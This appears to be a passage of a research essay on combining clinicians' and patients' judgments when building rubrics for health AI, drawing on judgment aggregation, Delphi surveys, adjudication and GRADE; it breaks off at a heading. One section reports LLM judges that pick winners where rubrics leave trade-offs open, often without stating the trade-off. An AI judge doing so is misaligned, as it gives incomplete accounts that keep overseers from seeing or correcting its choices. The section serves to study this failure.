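*A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2007) proves that dividing the questions differently would not help if they are connected. Questions are connected when, for any two of them, some answer to one can rule out some answer to the other, given what the group has settled elsewhere. No rule can then handle every combination of consistent opinions, give two separate groups the final say on at least one question each, respect every unanimous verdict and always produce a consistent result. This holds even if a group has the final say only when all its members agree. The theorem generalises a conflict that the economist Amartya Sen found in 1970 between individual rights and unanimous preferences.

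Dietrich and List discuss several ways out, which would work as follows on a rating panel:

- Patients accept the clinicians' verdict on accuracy before they judge the response as a whole. They then find it acceptable, so the rejection is no longer unanimous. A single patient who does this is enough.
- Raters leave questions outside their own area blank. A clinician with no opinion on clarity cannot say whether the response is acceptable, so again there is no unanimous rejection to overrule.
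- Groups have the final say only on questions that are not connected. This is rarely possible, because a decision about the whole response connects all the criteria it depends on.
- A group loses its final say when everybody rejects the result, or else the organisers accept that they will sometimes overrule everybody.

For factual questions, the choice in the last of these depends on which verdict is more likely to be right. If errors are independent, the starting odds are even and the accuracies are those used above, the response in the table has a 98% chance of being both accurate and clear. The clinicians are probably wrong about clarity and the patients are probably wrong about accuracy, so the unanimous rejection combines two different mistakes. The verdict reached by dividing the criteria between the groups is therefore the better one to use here, although a response that everyone rejects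 is worth checking again in case the raters share an error or the rubric omits something.

There is no such calculation for questions of value. If patients have the final say on tone because they have to live with it, Dietrich and List would treat this as a right. Whether a unanimous panel should override it depends on how much one values that right.

### Criteria that mix fact and value

Dividing the criteria between groups works best when each criterion clearly belongs to one group. "Advises emergency care when appropriate" does not clearly belong to clinicians, though most designers would give it to them because it sounds like a medical question. What counts as "appropriate" also depends on how many needless hospital visits are worth accepting to catch one serious illness.

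Let p be the chance that a child with certain symptoms is seriously ill, M the harm of missing the illness and N the harm of a needless visit. Advising emergency care does less expected harm than staying at home if pM is greater than (1 − p)N, or

p > N / (M + N)

Suppose 30 in every 1,000 toddlers with these symptoms have a serious infection. Sending all of them to hospital would catch 30 infections and cause 970 needless visits, or about 32 for each infection. A rater who thinks missing an infection is 99 times as bad as a needless visit would want the response to advise emergency care whenever the risk is above 1%, so also in this case. A rater who thinks it is 19 times as bad would set the threshold at 5%, and so would not want that advice here. The two can give opposite grades even if they agree on every medical fact. If only clinicians grade this criterion, they use their training to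 judge how much risk there is, but they also decide how much risk parents should accept, which their training doesn't help with.

A designer can separate the two parts:

1. Clinicians estimate the chance of serious illness from the symptoms in the conversation, using studies where they exist.
2. The people who would bear the consequences say how many needless visits they would accept to catch one serious illness. If the answer is 49, the threshold is 1 in 50, or 2%.
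3. The designer compares the two numbers and writes a specific criterion. Here the risk of 3% is above the threshold of 2%, so the criterion becomes "advises taking the child to an emergency department today".

Different groups can then disagree about one part without revisiting the other. For example, new evidence that puts the risk at 1% changes the criterion without any change in people's values, while including more cautious parents on the panel changes the threshold even though the medical facts are the same.

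The separation is never perfect, because deciding what counts as "serious" is partly a value judgment. The estimate may also be too uncertain to show whether the risk exceeds the threshold, as when the threshold is 2% and the risk could be anywhere from 1% to 5%. Needless visits also delay other patients, so the public, as well as parents, has some claim to a say in the threshold. If people's thresholds differ widely, a better criterion might be "states the risk and which signs would make it higher", which leaves the decision to the parent. That is respectful, but it may not help a frightened parent who wants to be told what to do.

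Completeness depends on a similar threshold. DeLucia and colleagues counted an answer as complete if clinicians found no omissions or only mild ones, and by this standard 34% of 540 answers on mental health and prenatal care were incomplete. When one of the study's LLM judges marked a complete answer as incomplete, it had usually flagged a gap that wasn't essential (50–81% of such cases, depending on the set-up). The judge was stricter than the clinicians, so a more lenient threshold could help. When a judge marked an incomplete answer as complete, it had often missed the gap entirely (49–77%), which no change of threshold would fix.

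### Adding up points or setting gates

When a rubric adds up points, warmth and clarity can offset a dangerous error. Suppose "gives the correct maximum dose" is worth 8 points, and four criteria about warmth and clarity are worth 3 points each. A kind, clear response with the wrong dose earns 12 of 20 points, or 0.60. It outscores a blunt response that gives the right dose but meets only one of the other criteria, which earns 11 points, or 0.55.

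Raising the dose criterion to 13 points would put every response with the right dose ahead of every response with the wrong one. But the dangerous response would still score 12/25, or 0.48, and so look about half as good as a perfect response. A gate on the dose gives it 0. The threshold that Zheng and colleagues use, 10 criteria out of 30, does not exclude dangerous responses in this way, because a response can meet 10 criteria without meeting the ones on safety.

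A gate also makes one group's verdict final, including its mistakes. If three clinicians are each right 90% of the time, their majority wrongly fails 2.8% of safe responses. With ten such gates and independent errors, about 25% of safe responses would fail at least one. Patients could reasonably ask for gates too, since an accurate response that nobody understands is useless. But each additional gate gives another group a veto, so gates are best for a few serious dangers that graders can check against evidence. Gates are less useful for comparing weak models, because a model that nearly passes gets the same zero as one that fails badly.

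When people combine criteria, many use something closer to a pass-or-fail test than a weighted sum. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) cites an interview study about who should receive a donated kidney. Half of the 20 participants used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum cannot express. Kitch and Shah proved that a weighted sum fitted to such judgments can, in the worst case, predict them about as badly as guessing. A designer who infers a rubric's points from raters' overall scores could therefore mistake a refusal to tolerate dangerous advice for a large weight that other strengths can offset.

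Evaluators also differ in how they combine the same criteria. Kitch and Shah analysed reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference whose reviewers rate each paper's contribution, soundness and presentation before giving an overall score. They estimate that nearly 16% of decisions would change if all reviewers combined these ratings in the same way. The estimate depends on a simplified model of how the conference decides, but it suggests that letting each rater choose how to combine criteria can matter a lot.

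The exact points assigned to each criterion may matter less than the choice between sums and gates. DeLucia and colleagues scored the completeness of model answers to 1,281 HealthBench conversations, once with the physicians' points and once with equal points, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.993. However, they left out criteria with negative points, so the result is weak evidence about how heavily a rubric should penalise dangerous advice.

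### Trade-offs that nobody stated

Some rubrics list criteria without giving points, gates or an order of priority, so they don't determine which response is better when one is more accurate and the other is clearer. A judge that picks a winner anyway has made a trade-off that the rubric doesn't specify. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* calls this "silent value completion" and tests how often LLM judges do it.

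In the simplest test, the researchers told judges which response was better on each of five criteria. They allowed a judge to pick a winner only if one response was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and they explicitly banned majority voting. Six open-weight models, running without step-by-step reasoning, handled every clear case correctly. But when each response was better on something, they still picked a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 cases. Some of these choices depended on the order in which the responses appeared. In all 577 choices that stayed the same when the order was swapped, the model had picked the response that won on more criteria, as it would under the banned majority vote. In effect, it gave every criterion the same weight, so a formatting rule counted as much as a correct answer.

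Reasoning fixes much of this, but only when there is a rule to follow. In a similar test with reasoning, three models broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgments. GPT-6.1-sol, a stronger model that read the actual responses, never broke it in 400 judgments of conflicting pairs. When the researchers removed the rule and left the trade-offs unspecified, the same model picked a winner in 176 of the 400. In 119 of those 176, it did not state its trade-off, so someone reading the scores could not notice it.

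A clear rule for combining criteria also can't correct the grades it combines. The researchers took pairs of responses where four people had agreed that each response was better in some way. Even with the explicit rule, GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgments because it had graded the criteria differently from the people.

Rubric designers who cannot agree on exact weights can set a range for each criterion and declare a winner only if every weighting within those ranges gives the same result. One test of this method used 30,425 comparisons that people had made between AI systems on four criteria, one of which covered trust, ethics and safety. In 78.0% of cases, one response was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, so no weights were needed. Allowing each criterion between 20% and 40% of the total weight settled another 756 cases, in which three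 criteria favoured one response and the fourth favoured the other. The verdicts that relied on these ranges disagreed with people's overall preferences 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for those that needed no weights.

A different range of weights allowed safety up to 55% and each of the other criteria up to 40%. It settled 518 of the 756 cases and left a person to decide the other 238, in which safety was the only criterion favouring one of the responses. A rule that always put safety first would have chosen the safer response in all 238.

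## Delphi rounds and discussion between raters

Every rule so far combines the raters' judgments as they stand. Raters can also change their minds when they learn what others think, which may leave less disagreement to resolve. In a Delphi survey, people rate a list of items in private, see a summary of everyone's ratings, and then rate the items again.

Most of the evidence on mixed panels comes from medical research, where patients and professionals use Delphi surveys to choose "core outcomes", the short list of results that every trial of a treatment should measure. Choosing core outcomes is much like choosing criteria for a rubric, since both start with a long list of candidates and people who disagree about what matters.

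### From a long list to a rubric

*The COMET Handbook*, a guide to developing core outcome sets, describes the procedure and the choices within it. Applied to a health rubric, it works like this:

1. The organisers collect candidate criteria from guidelines, earlier rubrics and interviews with patients. They write them in plain language and try them out on a few people.
2. Before anyone rates anything, they publish the groups, the rule for keeping a criterion and the rule for stopping.
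3. Everyone privately rates each candidate from 1 to 9. Ratings of 1–3 mean limited importance, 4–6 important but not critical, and 7–9 critical. Raters can also answer "unable to score" or suggest new criteria.
4. The organisers send each person their own ratings and a summary of the group's, without names.
5. Everyone rates the candidates again and is free to keep or change each rating.
6. The organisers apply the published rule. Unsettled criteria go to another round or to a meeting.

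Most core outcome surveys have two or three rounds, and organisers usually keep each one open for two or three weeks. They can fix the number of rounds or stop when few people are still changing their ratings. Either way, they have to set the stopping rule and the definition of consensus before they see any results, because otherwise they could choose a definition that keeps the criteria they like.

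A common rule keeps an item if at least 70% of raters give it 7–9 and fewer than 15% give it 1–3. The second condition stops the majority from overriding a sizeable minority who think the item hardly matters. *Development of a Core Outcome Set for research studies with older adults* (2026), a protocol for emergency-department research, applies nearly the same rule within each group of participants.

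Suppose 20 clinicians and 80 parents rate four candidates for a rubric on toddlers' fevers. The ratings are invented, and each cell gives the share who chose 7–9, then the share who chose 1–3:

| Candidate criterion | Clinicians | Parents | All 100 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| States correctly which signs need urgent care | 95%, 0% | 90%, 0% | 91%, 0% |
| Gives the medicine dose by the child's weight | 80%, 5% | 60%, 10% | 64%, 9% |
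| Acknowledges that the parent is worried | 45%, 20% | 80%, 5% | 73%, 8% |
| Advises seeing a doctor within a day | 70%, 20% | 85%, 5% | 82%, 8% |

Requiring both groups to pass a criterion keeps only the first, while requiring just one group to pass it keeps all four. Pooling keeps everything except the dose, because parents outnumber clinicians four to one. *The COMET Handbook* warns about this effect and adds that patients gave higher average ratings than professionals in three studies, so pooling would not be neutral even with equal numbers.

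Real projects have used different rules. *Surgical Handover Core Outcome Measures (SH-CORE)* (2024) requires every group to pass an outcome. *Informing Decision‐Making About Caesarean Birth* (2025) kept an item if at least 80% of either group rated it critical and fewer than 15% of each group rated it of limited importance. In the fever example, the second rule keeps the urgent signs and the dose but drops the other two criteria, because 20% of the clinicians gave them low ratings. Under this rule, a group can add a criterion it cares about strongly unless a sizeable minority of the other group thinks it unimportant.

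The ratings cannot serve as the rubric's points, because a rater can give every criterion a 9. Raters could instead divide 100 points among the remaining criteria, a method that *The COMET Handbook* lists as an alternative to rating. They would then see each group's median division and divide the points again. Suppose that after two rounds the clinicians still want 60 points for the urgent signs and the parents want 40. The organisers know how far apart the groups are, but they still need representation weights to settle on a number. Weighting the groups equally would give 50.

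### Whose ratings people see

Organisers also have to decide whether to show raters what the other group thinks. Brookes, Macefield and colleagues (2016), in *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback*, tested this in three real Delphi surveys. In two of them, raters chose outcomes for trials of colorectal cancer surgery and breast reconstruction. In the third, they chose what surgeons should tell patients before surgery for oesophageal cancer.

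In three surveys, patients and professionals rated 93, 34 and 67 items from 1 to 9. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to see either their own group's first-round results or both groups' results, shown separately. Between 69 and 190 people from each group returned the second questionnaire in each survey. A group kept an item after the second round if the group's ratings of it met the 70% and 15% rule.

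| Survey and feedback | Both groups kept | Only patients kept | Only professionals kept | Neither kept | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal, own group | 10 | 5 | 11 | 20 | 65% |
| Colorectal, both groups | 10 | 3 | 9 | 24 | 74% |
| Breast, own group | 16 | 4 | 2 | 12 | 82% |
| Breast, both groups | 17 | 2 | 0 | 15 | 94% |
| Oesophageal, own group | 11 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 65% |
| Oesophageal, both groups | 14 | 4 | 7 | 26 | 78% |

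Agreement was higher in all three surveys when people saw both groups' results. Seeing both seems to have affected the direction in which people changed their ratings, since they didn't change them more often or by more. In most cases people changed their ratings of about half of the items whichever feedback they got, and the average change was between 0.8 and 1.7 points. Patients' and professionals' average ratings also ended up closer together with feedback from both groups, although in the colorectal survey that difference could be due to chance (P = .08).

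This is good evidence that showing both groups' views brings the groups closer, but agreement on what to keep increased less than the percentages suggest. In the colorectal survey, patients and professionals both kept ten items under either kind of feedback. Overall agreement rose only because both groups dropped four more items. Among items that at least one group kept, the share that both kept rose only from 38% to 45%.

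Another problem with the oesophageal comparison is that its two rows cover different items. Participants who saw only their own group's results rated only the items their group had kept after the first round, so patients and professionals had 29 items in common. Those who saw both groups' results rated 51 items, including 22 that one group had rejected. The researchers corrected this design in the other two surveys.

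The feedback also changed which items were kept. Within the same group of participants, between 3% and 22% of items passed under one kind of feedback and failed under the other. The figure was highest for colorectal patients, who kept 15 items after seeing only other patients' ratings and 13 after seeing both groups' ratings. Only nine items were on both lists.

Some of that difference must be due to chance. With about 43 patients in each half of the survey, the share who rate an item 7–9 has a standard error of about seven percentage points when the true share is 70%. An item with exactly 70% support would pass in one half and fail in the other about 50% of the time, even if everyone saw the same feedback. Brookes and colleagues report that for roughly a third of the items with different results, the two halves differed by less than five percentage points.

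The organisers' rule for combining the groups can matter more than the feedback. With own-group feedback, the colorectal list would have 10 items if both groups had to agree and 26 if one group's agreement were enough. Changing the feedback would only shorten the longer list to 22 items.

### Learning or conformity

Raters who move towards each other may have learned something, or they may just dislike being in the minority. In the first round of the colorectal survey, patients gave the item "passing blood" an average of 7 and professionals gave it 5. Of the patients who then saw only other patients' ratings, 79% rated it as essential, compared with 55% of those who also saw the professionals' ratings, so in the second group the item fell below the 70% line.

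Those patients may have inferred that surgeons knew something that made the symptom less useful to measure. But the feedback contained only average ratings, which showed that professionals disagreed with them but gave them no medical reason to change their minds. Such disagreement is some evidence about a factual question, but much weaker evidence about how much a symptom should matter to the people who have it.

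Another item fits neither explanation. Professionals gave the number of lymph nodes removed a higher rating than patients did (8 versus 7), so seeing the professionals' ratings should have led patients to raise their own. Instead, 56% of the patients who saw them rated the item as essential, compared with 74% of those who saw only other patients' ratings. Chance may partly explain both examples, since the gaps are about 2.5 and 1.8 standard errors and Brookes and colleagues picked the two items from a list of 46.

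Professionals sometimes respond more than patients do to seeing the other group's ratings. Macefield, Blencowe and colleagues (2013), in *Core outcome set development*, gave an early account of the oesophageal survey. Professionals who saw both groups' ratings kept 21 items, while those who saw only their own group's kept 16. The type of feedback made little difference to patients, who kept 18 items after seeing both groups' ratings and 20 after seeing only their own group's.

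These surveys can't separate learning from conformity, because there is no correct list of core outcomes to compare the results with. For a health rubric, several tests could:

- Include some factual criteria with known answers. Learning should move raters towards the right answer even when the majority is wrong.
- Give some raters the other group's reasons without the numbers, and others the numbers without the reasons. People who are learning should respond to good reasons, while people who are conforming should respond to the numbers.
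- Label the same average as the clinicians' view for some raters and the patients' view for others. On a question of taste, a larger response to the clinicians' label would suggest deference. (The organisers would have to explain the deception afterwards.)
- Ask everyone to rate again in private a few months later. Opinions that drift back were probably not firmly held.

Brookes and colleagues describe an experiment in which Meijering and Tobi gave some Delphi participants only reasons and others reasons with summary statistics. Both groups changed their ratings by similar amounts, but the group that got only reasons agreed less afterwards. People who saw the statistics seem to have used them as a common point to move towards, which looks more like conformity than learning.

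### People who leave and lists that grow

Ratings can also appear to converge when dissenters drop out, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 65 of 100 raters give a criterion 7–9, so it fails the 70% rule. If 20 of the other 35 feel outnumbered and ignore the second questionnaire, support rises to 65 of 80, or 81%, and the criterion passes. *The COMET Handbook* suggests that a response rate of around 80% in each group is usually satisfactory, and that organisers should check whether the people who left had rated the items differently from those who stayed. They should check individual items, because someone who rates half the list higher than average and the other half lower will look typical overall.

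More rounds don't reliably produce a shorter list either. In *Optimising the Delphi survey method during core set development*, Chalmers, Coulman and colleagues (2026) asked professionals to rate 97 items for an international register of obesity surgery. Before the second round, they told about half of the participants which five items in each section had been the most popular, hoping to help them prioritise. This made little difference. The number of items that met the 70% threshold rose from 53 to 66 among participants who got the extra information, and from 58 to 70 among the others. Only 45% of those who started the survey returned for the second round. The project reached its final list of 12 items only after a consensus meeting.

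A real-time Delphi shortens the wait by letting people see others' responses as soon as they have given their own. *Multi-Round versus Real-Time Delphi survey approach for achieving consensus* randomly assigned 222 parents, health professionals and researchers to this format or to three ordinary rounds, to choose outcomes for treatments of newborns with a brain disorder. In the real-time version 83% finished, compared with 54% in the three-round version, but fewer people changed their ratings after seeing others' responses. The two versions gave different results for 26 of the 92 outcomes. That is a large difference for a change in format, although some of it must be due to chance, as in the surgical surveys.

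### What discussion can settle

Discussion lets raters show each other evidence, which averaging their scores does not. Suppose a response omits a warning sign, and each of three raters independently has a 40% chance of noticing. A majority vote catches the omission 35% of the time. If one person who notices can always convince the others by showing them the guideline, the group catches it 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³). Accepting any single rater's report would catch just as many omissions, but discussion also lets the group reject false alarms.

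Doctors who grade medical images use this method and call it adjudication. In *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2018) studied retinal photographs graded for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Retinal specialists discussed their grades until they agreed, and the researchers treated the agreed grades as correct. By that standard, a majority vote of general ophthalmologists found only 83.8% of the moderate or worse cases, although it correctly classified 98.1% of the other photographs.

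Voting and discussion produced different grades for 193 photographs. The most common reasons were missed microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in blood vessels (36%), marks that came from the imaging rather than the eye (20%) and misclassified bleeding (16%). One person who notices such an error can show it to the others. However, the comparison is biased towards discussion, because the grade the specialists agreed on was counted as correct and because they had more training than the people who voted.

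Discussion doesn't resolve every disagreement. In *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication* (Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues, 2019), 36 expert panels discussed 4,543 cases while classifying stages of sleep. The experts' backgrounds, the quality of the recordings and the clarity of the guidelines all affected whether experts disagreed at first and whether they could resolve the disagreement, but in different ways. The discussions also led to significant changes in measurements that doctors use to decide on treatment.

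A rubric panel could discuss only the grades on which raters differ, and record how each discussion ends. If a rater changes a grade after someone points to a sentence in the response, the first grade was probably a slip. If nobody changes a grade and both sides quote the same sentence, the criterion may need rewriting or the raters may want different things from a response. If the group keeps talking until everyone agrees, the last rater to give in may do so only because they are tired, and the panel loses the information about why the raters disagreed.

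### Status in mixed groups

A parent may find it hard to contradict a paediatrician, even about whether parents would understand a response. *The COMET Handbook* notes that the way professionals talk, and even their body language, can exclude patients or subtly undermine them. There is little direct evidence on how often patients defer to professionals in meetings. Some organisers hold separate meetings so that patients can speak freely, while others bring everyone together so that people can respond to each other. The handbook calls for research on this choice.

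Anonymous ratings remove some of the pressure. But feedback by group still shows patients what "health professionals" think, and that label itself carries status. Biggane, Williamson and colleagues (2019), in *Participating in core outcome set development via Delphi surveys*, interviewed 13 patients and 11 professionals who had taken part in seven such surveys. Even one of the health professionals described "moments of almost insecurity" on seeing the experts' ratings.

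For some patients, confusion about the task was the bigger obstacle. One feared that she had contributed nothing because she "really wasn't sure" what she was doing. People were also unsure whose views to give. Some patients answered only for themselves, one drew on what other patients had told her, and one woman rated outcomes that apply only to men by imagining herself in their place. If patients on a panel interpret the question so differently, their average rating is hard to interpret. Almost all of the people interviewed said they had professional occupations, so these problems may be worse among patients in general.

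Biggane and colleagues recommend telling people to give their own view in the first round. In later rounds, organisers should ask them to consider the other ratings but say clearly that they don't have to change theirs. Carers who answer for a patient should instead first give the view they think the patient would have. This advice is easy to follow and addresses conformity directly, but the interviews could not show whether it works.

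At meetings, a facilitator can invite quieter people to speak. *The COMET Handbook* recommends considering whether the facilitator is independent and can draw everyone in without pressure. It also recommends sending people their own earlier ratings beforehand. A patient who arrives with a written record of rating something 9 may find that rating easier to defend. This advice is based on organisers' experience rather than on trials.

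The surgical handover protocol has several protections: facilitators without a vote present the survey results, the groups are equal in size, everyone votes anonymously after the discussion, and an outcome needs the support of 80% of all participants. With two equal groups, this threshold means that at least 60% of each group must be in favour. With five, an outcome could pass without a single vote from one group, so the threshold protects each group less as organisers add more groups. Requiring a minimum level of support in each group would prevent this.

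### A language model as mediator

Another way to keep confident speakers from dominating is to have people write to a mediator instead of talking to each other. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, trained a system based on language models to do this. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about the conditions for fair public debate. A small group uses it as follows:

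1. Each person privately writes an opinion on a question, such as a proposed law.
2. The system drafts several statements that the whole group might accept, and predicts how each member would rank them.
3. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose the drafts that the group sees.
4. The members rank these drafts and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The system revises the statement in light of the criticisms, and the members vote again.

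The experiments involved 5,734 people, who preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. People's opinions tended to converge after the process. Successful statements incorporated the minority's criticisms while respecting the majority's position. An online citizens' assembly representative of the UK population produced similar results.

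A preference of 56% is a modest lead, and the human mediators were participants given the role, not professional facilitators. As in a Delphi survey, people may also converge without having learned anything, in this case by accepting a fluent compromise.

The most serious limitation for health is that the system does not check facts. If most of a group believes that teething causes high fevers, a statement that everyone can accept may include that error. The experiments covered social and political questions, so they don't show how the method would work when clinicians and patients disagree about a medical answer. It seems better suited to wording a criterion about tone, or to finding a level of caution that most parents accept, than to deciding which signs are urgent.

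### Delphi panels for health AI

Researchers have begun to use Delphi surveys to decide how to evaluate health AI, but few of the participants have been patients. *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies* (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025) presents a checklist of what researchers should report when they test chatbots on health advice. The organisers invited 1,043 people, including clinicians, AI researchers, journal editors and patient partners, and 531 completed both rounds of the survey. Participants rated 140 candidate items from "include" to "exclude". The organisers combined "include" with "maybe include" and looked for at least 80% agreement.

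A panel of 48 people, four of them patient partners, then met online three times for a total of 12 hours and settled on 12 items with 39 parts. Huo and colleagues report that no item needed a vote because the panel discussed the contested ones until it reached consensus. Without a private vote at the end, nobody can tell whether everyone was persuaded or some members stayed silent, and the four patient partners were the people most likely to feel outnumbered.

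*Ethical integration of patient-reported outcomes and digital biomarkers in AI healthcare models* (2026) describes a Delphi survey on the responsible use of patients' data in health AI. Its final round had 27 participants, including eight who worked for technology companies and two patient representatives. The panel reached at least 80% agreement on 55 of 63 items. An item opposed by both patient representatives and supported by everyone else would still have had 93% agreement.

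For *Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Cancer Survivorship Questions in Hong Kong* (2026), researchers collected real questions from patient organisations and online communities. A Delphi panel of two family doctors, two oncologists and a nurse, rather than patients, then decided which questions mattered most for testing four chatbots. Clinicians have good reasons to prioritise questions where a wrong answer is dangerous, but they are less well placed to know which questions patients most want answered.

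Under a pooled 80% rule, a group can block an item only if it makes up more than a fifth of the panel. For patient representatives to be able to block an item, the survey on patients' data would have needed six of them instead of two, and the chatbot panel would have needed ten instead of four if it had voted by that rule. Applying the threshold separately to patients would let them block an item however few they were, but it works badly for very small groups. With two patients, a 70% threshold requires both to agree, so either one could veto any item.

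## What guideline panels do when members disagree

The organisers of a Delphi survey can drop an item that never reaches the threshold. Guideline panels, the committees that advise doctors on treatment, can rarely do this, because patients need care whether or not the experts agree. Two widely used methods let a divided panel reach a usable verdict. The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method labels a treatment "uncertain" when the panel is split, and GRADE separates strong recommendations from weak ones.

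### A median and a test for disagreement

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) developed their method in the 1980s to measure how often doctors performed procedures that patients didn't need. Clinical trials seldom cover every kind of patient, so a panel of experts extends the results to the rest. Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues (2001), in *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual*, describe these steps:

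1. Researchers review the evidence and list the types of patient who might have the procedure, with a definition of every term.
2. A panel of 7 to 15 members (originally nine) receives the review and the list. Each member privately rates the procedure for each type of patient, from 1 if the harms greatly outweigh the benefits to 9 if the benefits greatly outweigh the harms.
3. The members meet for a day or two. They see their own ratings and the spread of everyone's, and discuss the cases on which they differ.
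4. Each member rates every case again.

The procedure counts as appropriate if its median rating is 7–9, uncertain if it is 4–6, and inappropriate if it is 1–3. But if the members disagree, the procedure counts as uncertain whatever the median. On a nine-member panel, disagreement means at least three members rate the procedure 1–3 and at least three rate it 7–9.

Suppose two panels rate the advice "see a doctor today" for a toddler who has had a fever for three days but is drinking normally:

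| | Ratings | Median | Rated 1–3 | Rated 7–9 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First panel | 6, 7, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 | 7 | 0 | 8 | appropriate |
| Second panel | 1, 2, 2, 3, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9 | 7 | 4 | 5 | uncertain |

The median alone would approve the advice in both cases, but in the second panel that approval depends on one person. If the member who gave a 7 had given a 3, the median would have been 3.

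The meeting is meant to remove disagreement that comes from tiredness or misunderstanding, and the moderator does not push for consensus. If members find they are picturing different patients, they can split the case in two and rate each new case. A rubric panel could likewise split a criterion about "a toddler with a fever" into one for a two-day fever and one for a six-day fever.

Discussion increases agreement but often leaves most cases unsettled. In *Determining the Appropriateness of Spinal Manipulation and Mobilization for Chronic Neck Pain*, Coulter, Whitley and colleagues (2018) report that agreement rose after their panel met, but only to between 34% and 44% of cases.

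The panel can hold another round on whether the treatments it finds appropriate are also necessary, meaning that it would be wrong not to offer them. This distinction would be useful in rubrics, which often give points for advice that is merely acceptable. A response should lose points for leaving out necessary advice, but not advice that a good doctor might not mention.

### Panels of other sizes

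For larger panels, the manual raises the number of members needed at each end of the scale to four (for 11 to 13 members) and five (for 14 to 16). This works best when the panel size is a multiple of three, because the number needed is then exactly a third of the panel. Three members are more than a third of a panel of eight but less than a third of a panel of ten.

Researchers in Madrid therefore developed a test for panels of any size. It uses the 30th and 70th percentiles of the ratings, P₃₀ and P₇₀, which mark off roughly the middle 40% of the panel:

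spread = P₇₀ − P₃₀
asymmetry = distance between 5 and the midpoint of P₃₀ and P₇₀
disagreement if spread > 2.35 + 1.5 × asymmetry

In the second panel above, P₃₀ is 2.4 and P₇₀ is 8, so the spread is 5.6. Their midpoint is 5.2, which is 0.2 from 5, so the limit is 2.35 + 0.3 = 2.65. The spread exceeds the limit, so the panel disagrees. In the first panel, the spread is 1 and the limit is 6.1, so the panel does not disagree.

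The limit is higher for lopsided ratings because the researchers chose the constants to match the older rule as closely as possible. In the first 5,566 cases they tried, the two rules differed on only 96. Where the rules differ, Fitch and colleagues prefer the percentile test. In one of their examples, eight of 12 members rate a treatment 1–3 and the other four rate it 7 or 8. This counts as disagreement under the older rule but not under the percentile test, because two thirds of the panel are at the same end of the scale.

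That makes sense for a panel of colleagues, but it could be dangerous for a mixed one. In the reverse case, eight lay raters give a response 7, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9, and four clinicians give it 2, 3, 3 and 3. The spread is 3.5 and the limit is 3.78, so the percentile test detects no disagreement and the median of 7 stands. The older rule would mark the response as uncertain. The older rule is better when the minority are the people most likely to notice an error.

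### An "uncertain" grade

A rubric can apply the same idea to grades by marking a criterion as uncertain if at least a third of the raters say "met" and at least a third say "not met". In the fever example, 7 of 15 raters found criterion B met, so it would be uncertain. Criterion A would still count as met by 12 to 3, although two of the three dissenters are clinicians. Applying the rule within each group as well would show that the clinicians are split. But the groups would have to be larger than in the example, because one dissenter among three raters is enough to make a criterion uncertain.

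The designer also has to decide how an uncertain criterion affects the score. Leaving B out gives 8/8, which makes a disputed response look perfect, so the number of points in dispute should appear beside the score.

"Uncertain" also has two meanings in the RAND method. The members may be split, or most of them may think that benefits and harms are about equal. *The impact of patient preferences and costs on the appropriateness of spinal manipulation* (Herman, Whitley and colleagues, 2019) describes a panel on chronic low back pain that rated 318 of 450 cases uncertain, only one of them because of disagreement. A rubric should distinguish the two, since a split calls for finding out why people differ, while shared doubt suggests that a good response would express doubt too.

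### Separating the evidence from what patients want

A RAND rating combines facts and values in one number. A member who gives a treatment a 3 may doubt that it works, or may think that it works but isn't worth the side effects. GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation, has panels judge these things separately. Its Evidence to Decision framework is a form with a row for each judgment. According to Alonso-Coello, Oxman and colleagues (2016), in *GRADE Evidence to Decision (EtD) frameworks*, the main questions are:

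- How large are the benefits, and how large are the harms?
- How certain is the evidence (high, moderate, low or very low)?
- How much do patients value each outcome, and how much do they differ?
- Given all this, does the balance favour the treatment?

Other rows cover costs, fairness, acceptability and feasibility. The panel then decides whether to recommend the treatment, and whether strongly or weakly. A strong recommendation means almost all informed patients would want the treatment. A weak one, which GRADE also calls conditional, means most would want it but many would not.

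Suppose that for every 1,000 patients, a drug prevents 10 strokes and causes 20 serious stomach bleeds. A patient who thinks a stroke is three times as bad as a bleed would take the drug, because 10 × 3 is more than 20, but one who thinks it is only one and a half times as bad would refuse, because 10 × 1.5 is less than 20. (Three is about the typical ratio, according to a review that Alonso-Coello and colleagues cite.) Both patients understand the evidence, so if many patients hold each view, the recommendation should be weak. If the drug caused only two bleeds, both would take it, and the recommendation could be strong.

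Poor evidence can also make a recommendation weak, even if all patients want the same thing. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025) advises panels to make strong recommendations only when certainty in the evidence is high or moderate, except in special circumstances, and to state the values behind each recommendation.

Alonso-Coello and colleagues use the real example of whether people with an irregular heartbeat should switch from warfarin to dabigatran, a newer blood thinner that doesn't require regular blood tests. In the main trial, dabigatran prevented about 11 strokes per 1,000 patients over two years. The panel weakly recommended switching for patients whose warfarin treatment was poorly controlled, and weakly recommended against it for those doing well on warfarin.

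One reason was that dabigatran would have cost about €30 million a year more for 66,000 patients, roughly €450 each, and the panel was advising a national health system. A panel advising individual patients with good insurance might have favoured the newer drug because it is less of a burden. Rubric designers who copy a national guideline can therefore turn a decision about a health budget into a standard for advice to one person. They need to decide whose perspective the rubric takes before they borrow recommendations.

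### Votes for a strong or weak recommendation

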